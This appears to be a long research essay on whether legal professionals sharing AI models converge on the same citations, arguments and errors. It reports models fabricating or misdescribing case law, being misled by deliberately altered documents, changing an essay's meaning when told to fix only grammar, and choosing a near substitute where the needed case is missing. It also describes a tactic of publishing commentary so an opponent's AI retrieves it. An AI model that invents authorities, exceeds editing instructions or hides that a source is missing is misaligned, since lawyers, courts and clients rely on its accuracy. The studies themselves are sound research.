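A famous decision appears in thousands of judgments, textbooks and articles, so a model has many chances to learn it, whereas a routine trial ruling may appear only once. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Large Legal Fictions*, using models that are now obsolete. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about randomly chosen federal cases, including which court had decided a case and who had written the opinion. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

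The models made the most mistakes about trial court cases, fewer about appeal court cases and the fewest about Supreme Court cases. Among Supreme Court decisions, they did better on prominent ones. Dahl and colleagues measured prominence with PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from cases that are themselves well cited. Three of the four models had error rates that dropped sharply for cases above the 90th percentile. Prominence did not explain all the differences. Among the appeal courts, the models did worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

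Dahl and colleagues warned that language models could create a legal "monoculture" by repeating a few prominent answers. But models that share this weakness don't always make the same mistakes. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, Llama 2 named Justice Story too often, while PaLM 2 favoured Justice McLean.

Newer models know more. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) took passages from American judgments that cite an earlier case and summarise its holding, removed the summary, and asked models to pick it from five options. Even when given only the case's citation, the strongest models were right about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing. But the test used only cases that judges had chosen to cite, so it is weak evidence of what models know about the many decisions that nobody cites.

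Models have also begun to name less famous cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 the same 92 requests for legal documents. The cases that GPT-3.5 named had a median of more than 500 citations, while the lowest median, for a GPT-4o model, was 105. This is good evidence that models won't always fall back on landmark cases. But a case with 105 citations is not obscure, and a model with a lower median could still give every lawyer the same lesser-known cases.

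Recent and very specific law remains difficult for language models. In the Colombian test described earlier, Manrique and colleagues also asked open questions. Of the ten that the 15 models did worst on, three asked which magistrate wrote a particular ruling, four asked for the exact article of a 2022 statute on conciliation, and three concerned recent decisions. Several of these sources were both recent and obscure, so the test can't separate the effects of recency and obscurity.

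When a model remembers the law poorly, it may make different mistakes more often than it repeats the same one. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to name a law that applied to an everyday problem, such as a landlord keeping a deposit. They put each question to each model ten times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the less likely that answer was to be wrong. If the same is true when different lawyers ask, two who ask about an obscure point will often get different wrong answers, and the disagreement would give them a reason to check.

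A model's memory still matters when a tool searches for cases, though less. A model that plans the search can look for cases it has memorised. It may also interpret a famous case partly from memory, even when given the text. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights, found in early trials that models had memorised cases, especially the much-discussed ones.

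### What the search passes on

Most retrieval systems retrieve text that resembles the question, which does not by itself favour famous cases. An early version of *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, describes an answer built around an unpublished opinion that other cases had cited only once. It was the wrong case for the question, and a system that also weighed prominence might have avoided it.

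Designers therefore have good reason to add measures of authority. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a prototype for copyright disputes that combines text similarity with a case's PageRank and the rank of its court. Higher courts' decisions also tend to receive more citations, so PageRank and court rank often promote the same cases. The prototype can then add decisions that the retrieved cases cite, which gives much-cited decisions another chance to be included. Users can change the weights, but if rival companies chose similar defaults and most lawyers kept them, searches would converge on well-known cases even with different models.

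The way developers test a search system can also favor popular cases. They often treat a decision as relevant if the judge in the test case cited it. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* (2026) points out that a decision's existing citation count then predicts its "relevance", so a system can score well partly by returning popular cases. The paper's method searches the descriptions that later judges wrote when they cited a case. It did better than ranking by citation count, so those descriptions contained useful information beyond popularity.

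Citations are an imperfect test of relevance. The British case *Donoghue v Stevenson* concerned a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposed snail in it, but *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) notes that judges around the world cite it for points unrelated to snails or ginger beer. A search system trained to predict citations could learn to suggest the case widely without learning which facts make it useful.

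Some systems exclude less popular material from the start. *AutoLAW* (2021), a tool that predicts which precedent supports an argument, was trained on the 5,000 passages that federal judges quoted most. Those passages accounted for 19% of all such citations but less than 0.5% of the passages quoted.

### What the model does with the results

After the search, the model chooses a few cases to cite. This step most resembles the experiment with scientific papers. In law, the model's input usually also includes the court's name and the date, and sometimes the number of later cases that cite the decision. The model may choose a Supreme Court decision because of the court's name, because that court writes the kind of general statement that models favour, or because the decision is the best authority. No published test seems to separate these reasons.

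Two recent studies test a related problem, which is how models respond to wrong documents or options. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered from memory, then with the correct documents, and then with documents the researchers had altered to suggest a wrong answer. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

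| Model | From memory | With correct documents | With altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

With the altered documents, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the documents had led them to wrong answers.

Molfetta and colleagues think larger models are more inclined to rationalise authoritative-looking text. A simpler explanation is that larger models make better use of whatever they read. Llama was the hardest to mislead, but it also gained the least from the correct documents. A human lawyer given a convincingly altered statute might do no better. The researchers also argue that the problem is worse in law than in medicine, but that varies by model. With altered text, GPT-OSS 120B got 54.8% of the medical questions right and only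 13.4% of the legal ones, whereas four of the seven models did worse in medicine.

Molfetta and colleagues show how easily a misleading document could cause several models to answer incorrectly. They measured how often each model was wrong, but not how often the models chose the same wrong answer. They also didn't test whether models prefer famous cases or higher courts.

A search can also miss the right authority. Demir replaced the correct summary with one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions in his test set, and let the models answer "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a summary in 38% to 86% of those questions. In one example, all six picked the same wrong summary, but one example can't show how often that happens. Most of the six were small, cheap models, and they ran on low reasoning settings, so the leading models may make this mistake less often.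 Still, the result suggests that when a search misses the decision a lawyer needs, a model will often use the nearest substitute instead of reporting that the decision is missing.

### How the three steps combine

Two products with the same preferences can still cite different decisions if they receive different ones to choose from. Suppose that 100 decisions would support a point, and two products each cite four of them. The table shows how many they would have in common on average. "Same ranking" means that both products rank the decisions in the same order and always cite the four highest-ranked ones they received.

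| What the searches return | How the products choose | Cases in common, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random 30 each | At random | 0.2 |
| The same 30 | At random | 0.5 |
| A separate random 30 each | Same ranking | 0.9 |
| A separate random 90 each | Same ranking | 3.3 |
| The same 30 | Same ranking | 4 |

If the searches differ as much as the older legal databases did, they can prevent most of the overlap that a shared preference would cause, but they prevent little of it once each product reads 90 cases. Real searches are not random, and if both favour well-known decisions, the overlap will be greater than in the table.

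### What different legal products cite

No study appears to have run the obvious test, which is to put many legal questions to CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé and count the authorities that their answers share. The closest is a small comparison from February 2025, in which three law librarians put three questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI (made by the legal research company vLex). LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) reports the results.

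One question was about the deadline for seeking permission to appeal while a federal case is still under way. All three products correctly answered ten days. Lexis and Westlaw cited substantially the same authorities, while Vincent cited different cases. Some of the agreement was inevitable, because a federal statute sets the deadline and any good answer should cite it.

The products differed more on a new California law about leave after a reproductive loss. Lexis and Westlaw found no explicit right for employees to sue. Vincent's answer was that there was one, partly because it found a regulation that the others had missed. The librarians did not say which answer was correct. On the third question, about appeals over class actions in California, all three gave the right legal standard. However, Lexis left out a rule that some appeals must be filed immediately, an omission that a lawyer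 comparing the answers would have noticed.

Three questions are far too few to estimate how often the products agree. The librarians also could not tell whether any of the products shared a model, because the companies did not disclose their models. One librarian pointed out that the same system gives a slightly different answer each time, so a proper study would need to repeat every question and compare the variation within each product with the variation between products.

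*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the published version of the earlier study of commercial tools, gives some indirect evidence. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of its questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42%. So on at least 23% of the questions, Lexis was accurate and Westlaw was not, which means the two products did not share all their mistakes. Both have changed a great deal since then, however, and accuracy rates don't show which cases they cited.

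In the invented price-fixing suit, the three products use the same Claude model, so they will probably agree on some optional citations. The experiment with scientific papers suggests that switching one product to a rival model would reduce that agreement only a little. How much the products would still agree depends largely on whether their searches return the same cases, and nobody outside the companies has measured that.

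## Do people who share a model frame the same arguments?

Two lawyers can cite the same cases and still draw different arguments from them. An invented dispute shows three ways their arguments could also converge. A lease lets a landlord enter a flat for repairs after giving "reasonable notice". The tenant is a nurse who works nights. The landlord texts the nurse at 9 a.m. on Monday, just after the nurse has gone to bed. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, a plumber walks in and wakes the nurse. The nurse sues, and both lawyers draft their briefs with products built on the same model.

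The briefs may end up with similar wording. Both might say that the court must balance the landlord's duty to maintain the property against the tenant's right to quiet enjoyment. That does little harm if the lawyers go on to disagree.

They may also come to make similar arguments in a similar order. Suppose both briefs discuss only how many hours' notice the nurse had. The judge may then never consider whether a text message is proper notice to someone who is asleep, or whether the repair could have waited for a day off.

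Or both lawyers may apply the vague word "reasonable" in the same way. If both assume that 24 hours is always enough, the nurse's lawyer gives up the main point without noticing, because the lease used a flexible word so that circumstances such as night shifts could count.

### When a standard turns into a rule

A legal standard, such as "reasonable notice", requires someone to judge what the circumstances call for, whereas a rule, such as a speed limit, sets a fixed requirement. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) tested whether models apply standards as people do. They asked 500 people and 26 models from six companies for 25 quantities, including the hours of notice that a landlord should give before entering. About half the people said what amount would be reasonable and the rest said what would be ideal, so the main comparison uses answers from roughly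 250 people. Each model answered each question 20 times, giving only a number.

The models' answers were mostly within the range of people's answers but varied less. Patel and colleagues measured spread as the median distance between the answers and their group's median. Of the 22 questions for which they report spread, the models had the smaller spread on 13, people had the smaller spread on five, and the groups tied on four.

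| Quantity | People's median (spread) | Models' median (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes (3) | 15 minutes (0) |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks (4) | 12 weeks (4) |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days (8) | 90 days (60) |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% (5) | 5% (2) |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution pollutes again | 50% (25) | 30% (10) |

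The models' answers hardly varied on some questions. Nearly all their answers for a landlord's notice were 24 hours. At least half of their answers for the price of a permit to demonstrate in a public park were $50, while people's answers had a spread of $75. Patel and colleagues also cite the models' answers of 12 months for a ban on working for competitors and zero for a technology company's yearly data breaches. The data breach question is a weak example, because at least half of the people also agreed on a single number.

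The models also tended to give governments and companies more leeway than people did. Besides the differences in the table, they allowed twice as long for tracking a suspect by GPS without a warrant and for banning someone from working for competitors. Patel and colleagues treat this pattern as tentative because they had not designed the questions to detect it. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people.

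Some of the tilt may come from legal rules. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, which is also the models' median, and California law presumes that 24 hours' notice from a landlord is reasonable. Patel and colleagues doubt that the models could have drawn the answers from their training data, but these two numbers are in statutes. If the numbers came from there, the models are less biased than they seem. That would not help the nurse if the flat is in a state without such a statute, because both lawyers would be working from another state's rule.

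Everyone in the study by Patel and colleagues answered the same bare questions, whereas lawyers describe their case. *LLMs in Court* found that leading models interpreted legal tasks differently, and that small changes to a prompt could change a model's legal conclusion. If the nurse's lawyer mentions the night shifts, the answer may no longer be 24 hours. The study is therefore good evidence of models' initial answers, but it doesn't show what lawyers who use them would eventually conclude.

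### Similar arguments from rival models

Models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. Jiang and colleagues tested many such questions in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). According to Patel and colleagues, the study found that a model repeats itself when given the same prompt again, and that different models give strikingly similar responses.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates with answers to the same questions from five models made by different companies. It also uses 61 longer debates from the Boston Review. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and supporting points and judged which ones matched. The table gives the results for the New York Times debates.

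| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments that nobody else in the group made | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Supporting points that nobody else made, among essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Essays that took a strong side on a yes-or-no question | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| Supporting paragraphs followed directly by a proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% |

In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced arguments for keeping essential hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine people made that argument, and others wrote about religious purification or cultural differences in hygiene.

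The 3.4% probably exaggerates the difference. Each model wrote several essays per debate, but the comparison used only one argument from each model, chosen to be typical. Suppose 40% of people each make a unique argument and the other 60% all make the same one. If five large panels of these people each put forward their most common argument, all five would match. The newspaper's editors also invited the human writers, probably looking for people who would disagree.

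A second test avoids the first problem. The researchers asked each model for a set of essays that varied as much as possible. The share of one-off main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, so models can produce variety on request. But much of this variety came from arguments that no person had made, and a typical model still found only about half of the arguments that people had made. Together, the five models found 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. So a lawyer who asks for more options will probably get the arguments that other lawyers would think of, but is less likely to get the unusual one.

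In the test closest to legal work, each model was given a real writer's main argument, background and tone and had to write an essay from that person's point of view, much as a lawyer tells a tool which side to argue. When one model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its supporting points were one-offs, compared with 41.0% for the people themselves. People tended to support their arguments with a particular case or a concrete remedy, while models more often used general principles or unnamed research. In the landlord's dispute, the tenant's right to quiet enjoyment would be a general principle, and the nurse being asleep would be a particular fact.

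*Argument Collapse* measures variety, not quality, and warns that its results may not carry over to legal reasoning. Legal briefs already follow a more fixed order than newspaper essays, so they have less structural variety to lose.

### What happens when people do the writing

Lawyers rarely file exactly what a model gives them, so experiments in which people write with a model are more relevant. In one of the earliest, Padmakumar and He (2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. Working with InstructGPT made different writers' essays more alike in both vocabulary and content, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026). Doshi and Hauser (2024), cited in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026), found that stories written with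 AI-generated ideas were also more alike.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on how people use the model. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini to use as they wished. The 28 who used it lightly or not at all wrote essays about as varied as those of the people without access. The other 27 had the model write much of the text. Their essays clustered tightly, and the share that took no side was 69% higher than among people without access.

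The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but the participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, which would make heavy users' essays more neutral regardless of the model's effect. Unlike the participants, a lawyer can't stay neutral, because the client has already chosen the side.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested editing, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students made small revisions that went in different directions, while the models made larger revisions that nearly all went in the same direction, generally towards supporting self-driving cars.

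This happened even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. A lawyer who missed a mistake like that in a brief could concede the case. These were small, cheap models, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

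Inoshita and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction also affects how much a model's rewrites vary. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions, and GPT-5 scored each version for qualities such as cohesion and depth of argument. The variance in cohesion scores fell by 68% to 78% under all three. Much of this was improvement, since the least cohesive third of the essays rose from an average of 2.1 to 4.1 out of 5 when the model was told simply to improve the essay. The variance in depth of argument fell by 47% under that instruction, but rose by 89% when the model was asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs.

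Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and is not built into it. That goes further than their measurements allow, because the similarity of essays' scores doesn't show how similar their arguments are. For example, a thousand essays could all gain the same counterargument while their depth scores became more varied. The students also took no part in the rewriting, so the study can't show which changes they would have accepted or rejected.

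### Code that looks alike but works differently

Gordon Burtch's study of programmers is the best evidence that people can share a model without thinking alike. Burtch analysed 61,565 submissions to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. The contests were on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Everyone in a contest has the same task, so similar programs can't simply reflect similar problems.

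The study starts with a choice that hardly matters. Programs that use random numbers often start from a fixed number, called a seed, so that other people can reproduce the results. Many programmers pick 42, a joke from Douglas Adams' novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used 42. By May 2026, 92% did. The share had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT, and it then rose by about 1.2 points a month. (Burtch's text gives 0.92 points, but in the regression that is the increase in the monthly rate.)

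Burtch then separated how the code was written from what it did. One measure compared the text of the programs, ignoring seeds and comments. The other used a model that recognises when two programs do the same job, even if the programmers named everything differently. The table shows the monthly estimates as total changes over the 42 months to May 2026, relative to the earlier trend, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It leaves out any sudden jump at ChatGPT's release because Burtch found no clear sign of one.

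| Measure of variety within a contest | Wording | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between submissions | −9% (−16% to −3%) | −5% (−16% to +5%) |
| Number of independent ways in which submissions vary | −20% (−30% to −10%) | +7% (−3% to +18%) |

The wording clearly became more alike. Burtch found no significant change in approach, but the first row is weak evidence that approach stayed varied, because its interval includes a fall in variety as large as any plausible fall for wording. The second row is much stronger evidence, because it makes a fall of more than about 3% unlikely.

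The convergence also appeared among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it. Submissions converged most in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts, but not in the choice of machine-learning algorithm. However, in contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, submissions were more alike in both wording and approach, though the association was about half as large for approach.

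Burtch's explanation is that people control some choices and leave others to the model. A programmer who asks for a particular algorithm will get it, but probably won't mention the random seed, so the model uses its default. Kaggle contestants also have reasons to stay in control, because they see their scores quickly and can't win by submitting what everyone else does. Burtch expects approaches to converge more where people have less reason to be different, or where they believe the model's choices are better than their own.

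Similar code may still have lowered contestants' final scores. During a contest, a public leaderboard scores submissions on part of the test data, and the final ranking uses a hidden part. In contests with more similar submissions, scores fell further from the leaderboard to the final ranking. The contestants may all have fitted their programs to the same quirks of the public part, although the association doesn't prove that similarity caused the fall.

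### Which of these does legal argument resemble?

If Burtch's explanation is right, the answer depends on what a lawyer decides before turning to the model. In the price-fixing suit, both lawyers asked whether the pass-through defence could block a class action. They had already chosen the argument, much as a programmer chooses an algorithm. A lawyer who uploads the case file and asks for a first draft leaves that choice to the model, and the result is more likely to resemble the essays in *Argument Collapse*. The two lawyers still can't reach the same conclusion, because their clients want opposite things. They are more likely to make the same supporting points and overlook the same questions.

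Lawyers also lack the quick feedback that Kaggle provides. They may wait months for a ruling, and the ruling may not show which argument worked or whether a different one would have done better. Lawyers who never learn that the model's first suggestion was mediocre have little reason to stop using it.

Readers may reward common arguments. *Argument Collapse* tested six automated evaluators, some of them trained on people's preferences. All six favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unusual ones, although for one evaluator the result on essays written by people could have been chance. In a Stanford study covered by Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*, law professors overwhelmingly preferred AI-generated answers to those of other law professors, and were much less likely to flag them as potentially misleading or harmful. This gives lawyers a good reason to use the AI's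 answers, but if they all do, courts will hear fewer different answers.

The line between wording and substance is also less clear in law than in code. A seed of 42 is harmless because almost any other number would do. In the nurse's case, the lawyers left the length of reasonable notice to the model, which defaulted to 24 hours, and the whole case could depend on that number. A model's default can therefore do far more damage in a brief than in a Kaggle submission, even if lawyers and programmers leave equally small details to the model.

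A lawyer can reject a model's default framing only after noticing it. The legal scholar Dana Neacsu argues, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Neacsu on the Ideology of Generative AI*, 2026), that an answer beginning "The law is" hides the work of choosing, comparing and interpreting sources. In *Knowledge Intermediaries*, Khan (2026) worries that attention to fabricated citations distracts from a larger change, in which lawyers and academics use generative AI in place of their own research and judgment.

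Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* that lawyers often struggle to understand AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them or adapt them to a client. On such issues, lawyers also have the fewest ideas of their own and are most likely to leave the framing to the model. But Schwarcz and colleagues give the difficulty of understanding these answers as a reason legal practice has changed little so far. If lawyers avoid using answers they can't evaluate, the same difficulty will slow convergence in framing.

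An opponent could also supply the shared framing on purpose. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, describes a tactic for questions on which little is available online. A lawyer publishes their own view and waits for the other side's AI to retrieve it. The example is a French dispute, conducted largely in academic journals, about which of two bodies could review a budget that the government adopts by ordinance.

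Legal argument probably resembles Kaggle when the lawyer already has a theory of the case, and the newspaper essays when the lawyer doesn't. This is an inference from experiments on students, programmers and online volunteers, who had no client, opponent or judge. A direct test would give many lawyers the same case file, let a randomly chosen half use one model, and compare the arguments each half made.

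### Judgments written with AI

Convergence matters more in judgments than in briefs, because judgments can become law. In Canada, judges may not delegate their decisions to AI, but some use it to summarise facts or law. *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, argues that this gradually turns judges from authors into editors of machine-generated text. On this view, the common law develops because judges reason in different ways, and it would narrow if they all started from a few models' drafts. *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write* (Mukherjee and Chakrabarty, 2026) asks how such tools will change what it means to "think like a lawyer".

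The column accepts that some conformity is good, since judges have to follow precedent, and cites a Canadian lawyer's doctoral thesis that calls for more standardised judgments. It objects to conformity that comes from training data and developers' choices instead of from the legal community. This distinction is reasonable and makes the concern harder to dismiss on the grounds that courts value consistency.

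The column relies partly on *Argument Collapse*, which is weak support for a claim about judges. The models in that study answered a question without any other material. A judge has evidence and two opposing briefs, and has to address the arguments in them even if a model would have chosen different ones. The briefs offer less protection if the lawyers used similar models, because a judge who summarises both briefs with a third tool won't find an argument that neither contains.

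Evidence on editing supports the column more strongly, but also suggests that it may understate the risk of using AI to check grammar. The column describes this as much safer than having AI draft a decision. That is probably right, but in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, the models changed the meaning of essays even when they were supposed to correct only grammar. A judge would need to compare the corrected text with the original, because a reason can still read well after its meaning has been reversed.

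If judges have already worked out their reasons and want help only with the prose, Burtch's results suggest that their judgments will converge mainly in wording. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models how far this could go. In one version, each writer's style settles at a weighted average of their own preferred style and the language model's fixed style. Suppose one judge prefers to open 80% of judgments with the facts, another prefers 20%, and the language model does it 50% of the time. If both judges give the language model half the weight, they end up at 65% and 35%. The gap halves and stays there however long they use the language model. It closes completely only if they give their own preferences no weight.

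Thejaswi and colleagues also show that writers may conform more than is best for everyone, because each benefits from clear, familiar prose and ignores the value that others get from a distinctive voice. Readers probably get less value from a distinctive voice in a judge than in a novelist, and someone with fifty judgments to read may prefer the familiar prose.

A shared bias toward one side would be more serious than a shared style. The column cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote more than 140,000 legal memos and systematically recommended prosecution, even when the prompt took the defence's side or the evidence was minimal. Similarly, Patel and colleagues found that their models accepted longer detention and longer waits for trial than people did. If many judges started from such drafts, the errors would mostly favour the same side and so would not cancel out across cases.

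The closest evidence about professional judgment comes from Abdulhai and colleagues' study of scientists' peer reviews for a leading machine-learning conference. A detection tool classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated, although the conference did not allow AI-generated reviews. The study compared human-written and AI-generated reviews of about 9,000 papers that had both. The AI-generated reviews scored papers a full point higher on average. They also put less weight on clarity and importance, and more on reproducibility and scalability.

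Reviewers, like judges, apply a vague standard, and in this case the standard seems to have shifted. The reviewers also had good reason to be careful, since senior colleagues could see their names. But those who used AI chose to break the rules, and people who do that to save time might have given more generous scores anyway.

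## Do shared mistakes reach practitioners, and who catches them?

In the invented price-fixing suit, three AI tools overstated what one decision held. Before that mistake can become binding law, four sets of readers must miss it: the lawyer who uses the tool, opposing counsel, the judge and the judge's clerks, and an appeal court. How likely they are to catch it depends partly on how careful they are and partly on whether they overlook the same things.

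### Four readers

Suppose two readers each overlook a mistake 10% of the time. As in the earlier example of two opposing lawyers, both overlook it 1% of the time if their errors are independent, 6.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 10% if they always overlook the same mistakes. The chance that both overlook it is p² + r × p(1 − p), where p is each reader's chance of overlooking it and r is the correlation between their errors. So if the first reader misses a mistake, an independent second reader will catch it 90% of the time, but a second reader whose errors have a 0.6 correlation with the first's will catch it only 36% of the time.

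The table tracks 1,000 mistakes in AI-written drafts through review by all four readers. In the middle column, the correlation is assumed to arise because some mistakes are harder to spot than others, with difficulty following a beta distribution.

| Mistakes still there after | Independent readers | Correlation of 0.6 | Identical readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer who used the tool | 100 | 100 | 100 |
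| Opposing counsel | 10 | 64 | 100 |
| The judge and clerks | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| The appeal court | 0.1 | 41 | 100 |

If the readers instead all rely on one answer for 60% of points and work independently on the rest, about 60 mistakes survive. In both versions, the third and fourth readers catch few additional mistakes. The bottom row also understates how many mistakes survive, because an appeal court sees only the cases that somebody appeals.

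Nobody has measured how correlated errors are among lawyers, clerks and judges. The 0.6 figure is close to what researchers have found for leading AI models on one task. People will share a model's mistakes only to the extent that they rely on it, which depends heavily on the kind of mistake.

A fabricated case is the easiest mistake to catch, an overstated holding is harder, and a missing case is the hardest. Sharing a model widens these differences. A search for a fabricated case will find nothing, even if the person searching used the same model as the person who cited it. But a clerk who asks an AI tool whether a real decision supports the brief may get the same misreading. To find a missing case, someone has to search differently, and two readers with the same tool are least likely to do that.

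Fabricated cases therefore dominate the public record. A judge who can't find a case can say so in one sentence, but it is often debatable whether a lawyer overstated a holding. The other two kinds of mistake matter more for a profession that shares a model because they are more likely to go unnoticed by every reader.

### What the public record counts

The fullest record is a database kept by Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,522 by the end of May 2026 and 2,203 when Demir consulted it on 19 October 2026. Of those 2,203 decisions, 1,264 were from 2026.

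These figures slightly overstate the growth. If 1,264 of the matters date from 2026, the other 939 are older, 227 more than the database held in late December. Most of those 227 must be older decisions that Charlotin found later. Still, with ten weeks of the year left, the 2026 total was already well above the total for all previous years combined.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that, of the 1,058 American cases of these mistakes recorded by June, about 60% came from unrepresented litigants and 40% from lawyers. It also notes that the record includes only cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

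Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Courts therefore seem to catch misdescriptions too, though perhaps mostly after an invented case has made them suspicious. Of the database's 50 newest entries at the end of May, 26 involved a misdescribed authority, and in 24 of those the filing also contained something invented. Careless filings may tend to contain both, but if courts caught misdescriptions equally well in filings where every case was real, the list would probably include more of those filings.

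### How often the tools are wrong

The best-known error rates for legal research products come from *Hallucination-Free?*, the study of commercial tools described earlier. Demir cites its finding that the tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. The companies have since rebuilt those products, so the figures are a poor guide to today's rates, but they show that a tool can search a real database and still misstate what it finds. Demir also notes that in October 2026 a federal court in New York dealt with filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

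For general chatbots, Liu and colleagues checked more than 8,000 citations from the test described earlier, in which eight ChatGPT models wrote legal documents on request. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name belonged to a different case. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations and the best GPT-4o model from mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%. If each citation's risk is independent of the others, a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1 has a 74% chance of containing at least one invented case, compared with 22% for the GPT-4o model. The real chances are probably lower for most lawyers, because Liu and colleagues modelled their requests on filings in which courts had already found fake citations.

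A newer test suggests that the best models now almost never invent law, at least where the law is a limited set of statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai law and checked whether the sections they cited from memory existed. The 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none of their citations. Several smaller models invented about a fifth, and GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%, or 11.1% after extra legal training. Thai statutes are much easier to memorise than millions of American decisions, so models may well invent citations more often in American law.

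Lower error rates don't necessarily mean fewer mistakes in court, because more people now use the tools, and Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document. Courts have also learned what to look for.

### What happens at each check

The lawyer using an AI tool has the best chance of catching its mistakes, but may not realise they are using one. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent in a High Court case. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an ordinary internet search, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Other lawyers have told courts that they had no time to check.

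Opposing counsel has a strong motive to look for errors. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to having revised the brief with AI, and filed a corrected version. It removed the quotation marks from the made-up quotations, which anyone could have found with a text search, but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, which could be found only by reading the decisions. The defendants had to point out those errors too.

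Judges sometimes repeat the mistakes. In a case about a man accused of abusing his son, the trial judge put bogus citations from the man's side into her ruling even though she had been warned about them. Atkins (2026) reports in *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law* that the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in May 2026 and found that the judge had "without doubt" abused her discretion. Charlotin's entry for the case lists the party using AI as "Lawyer, Judge". Neither the man's lawyer nor the judge stopped the mistake, and the other side had to appeal to get it removed. The appeal court's opinion, *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), is unpublished, so later courts and parties generally may not cite it.

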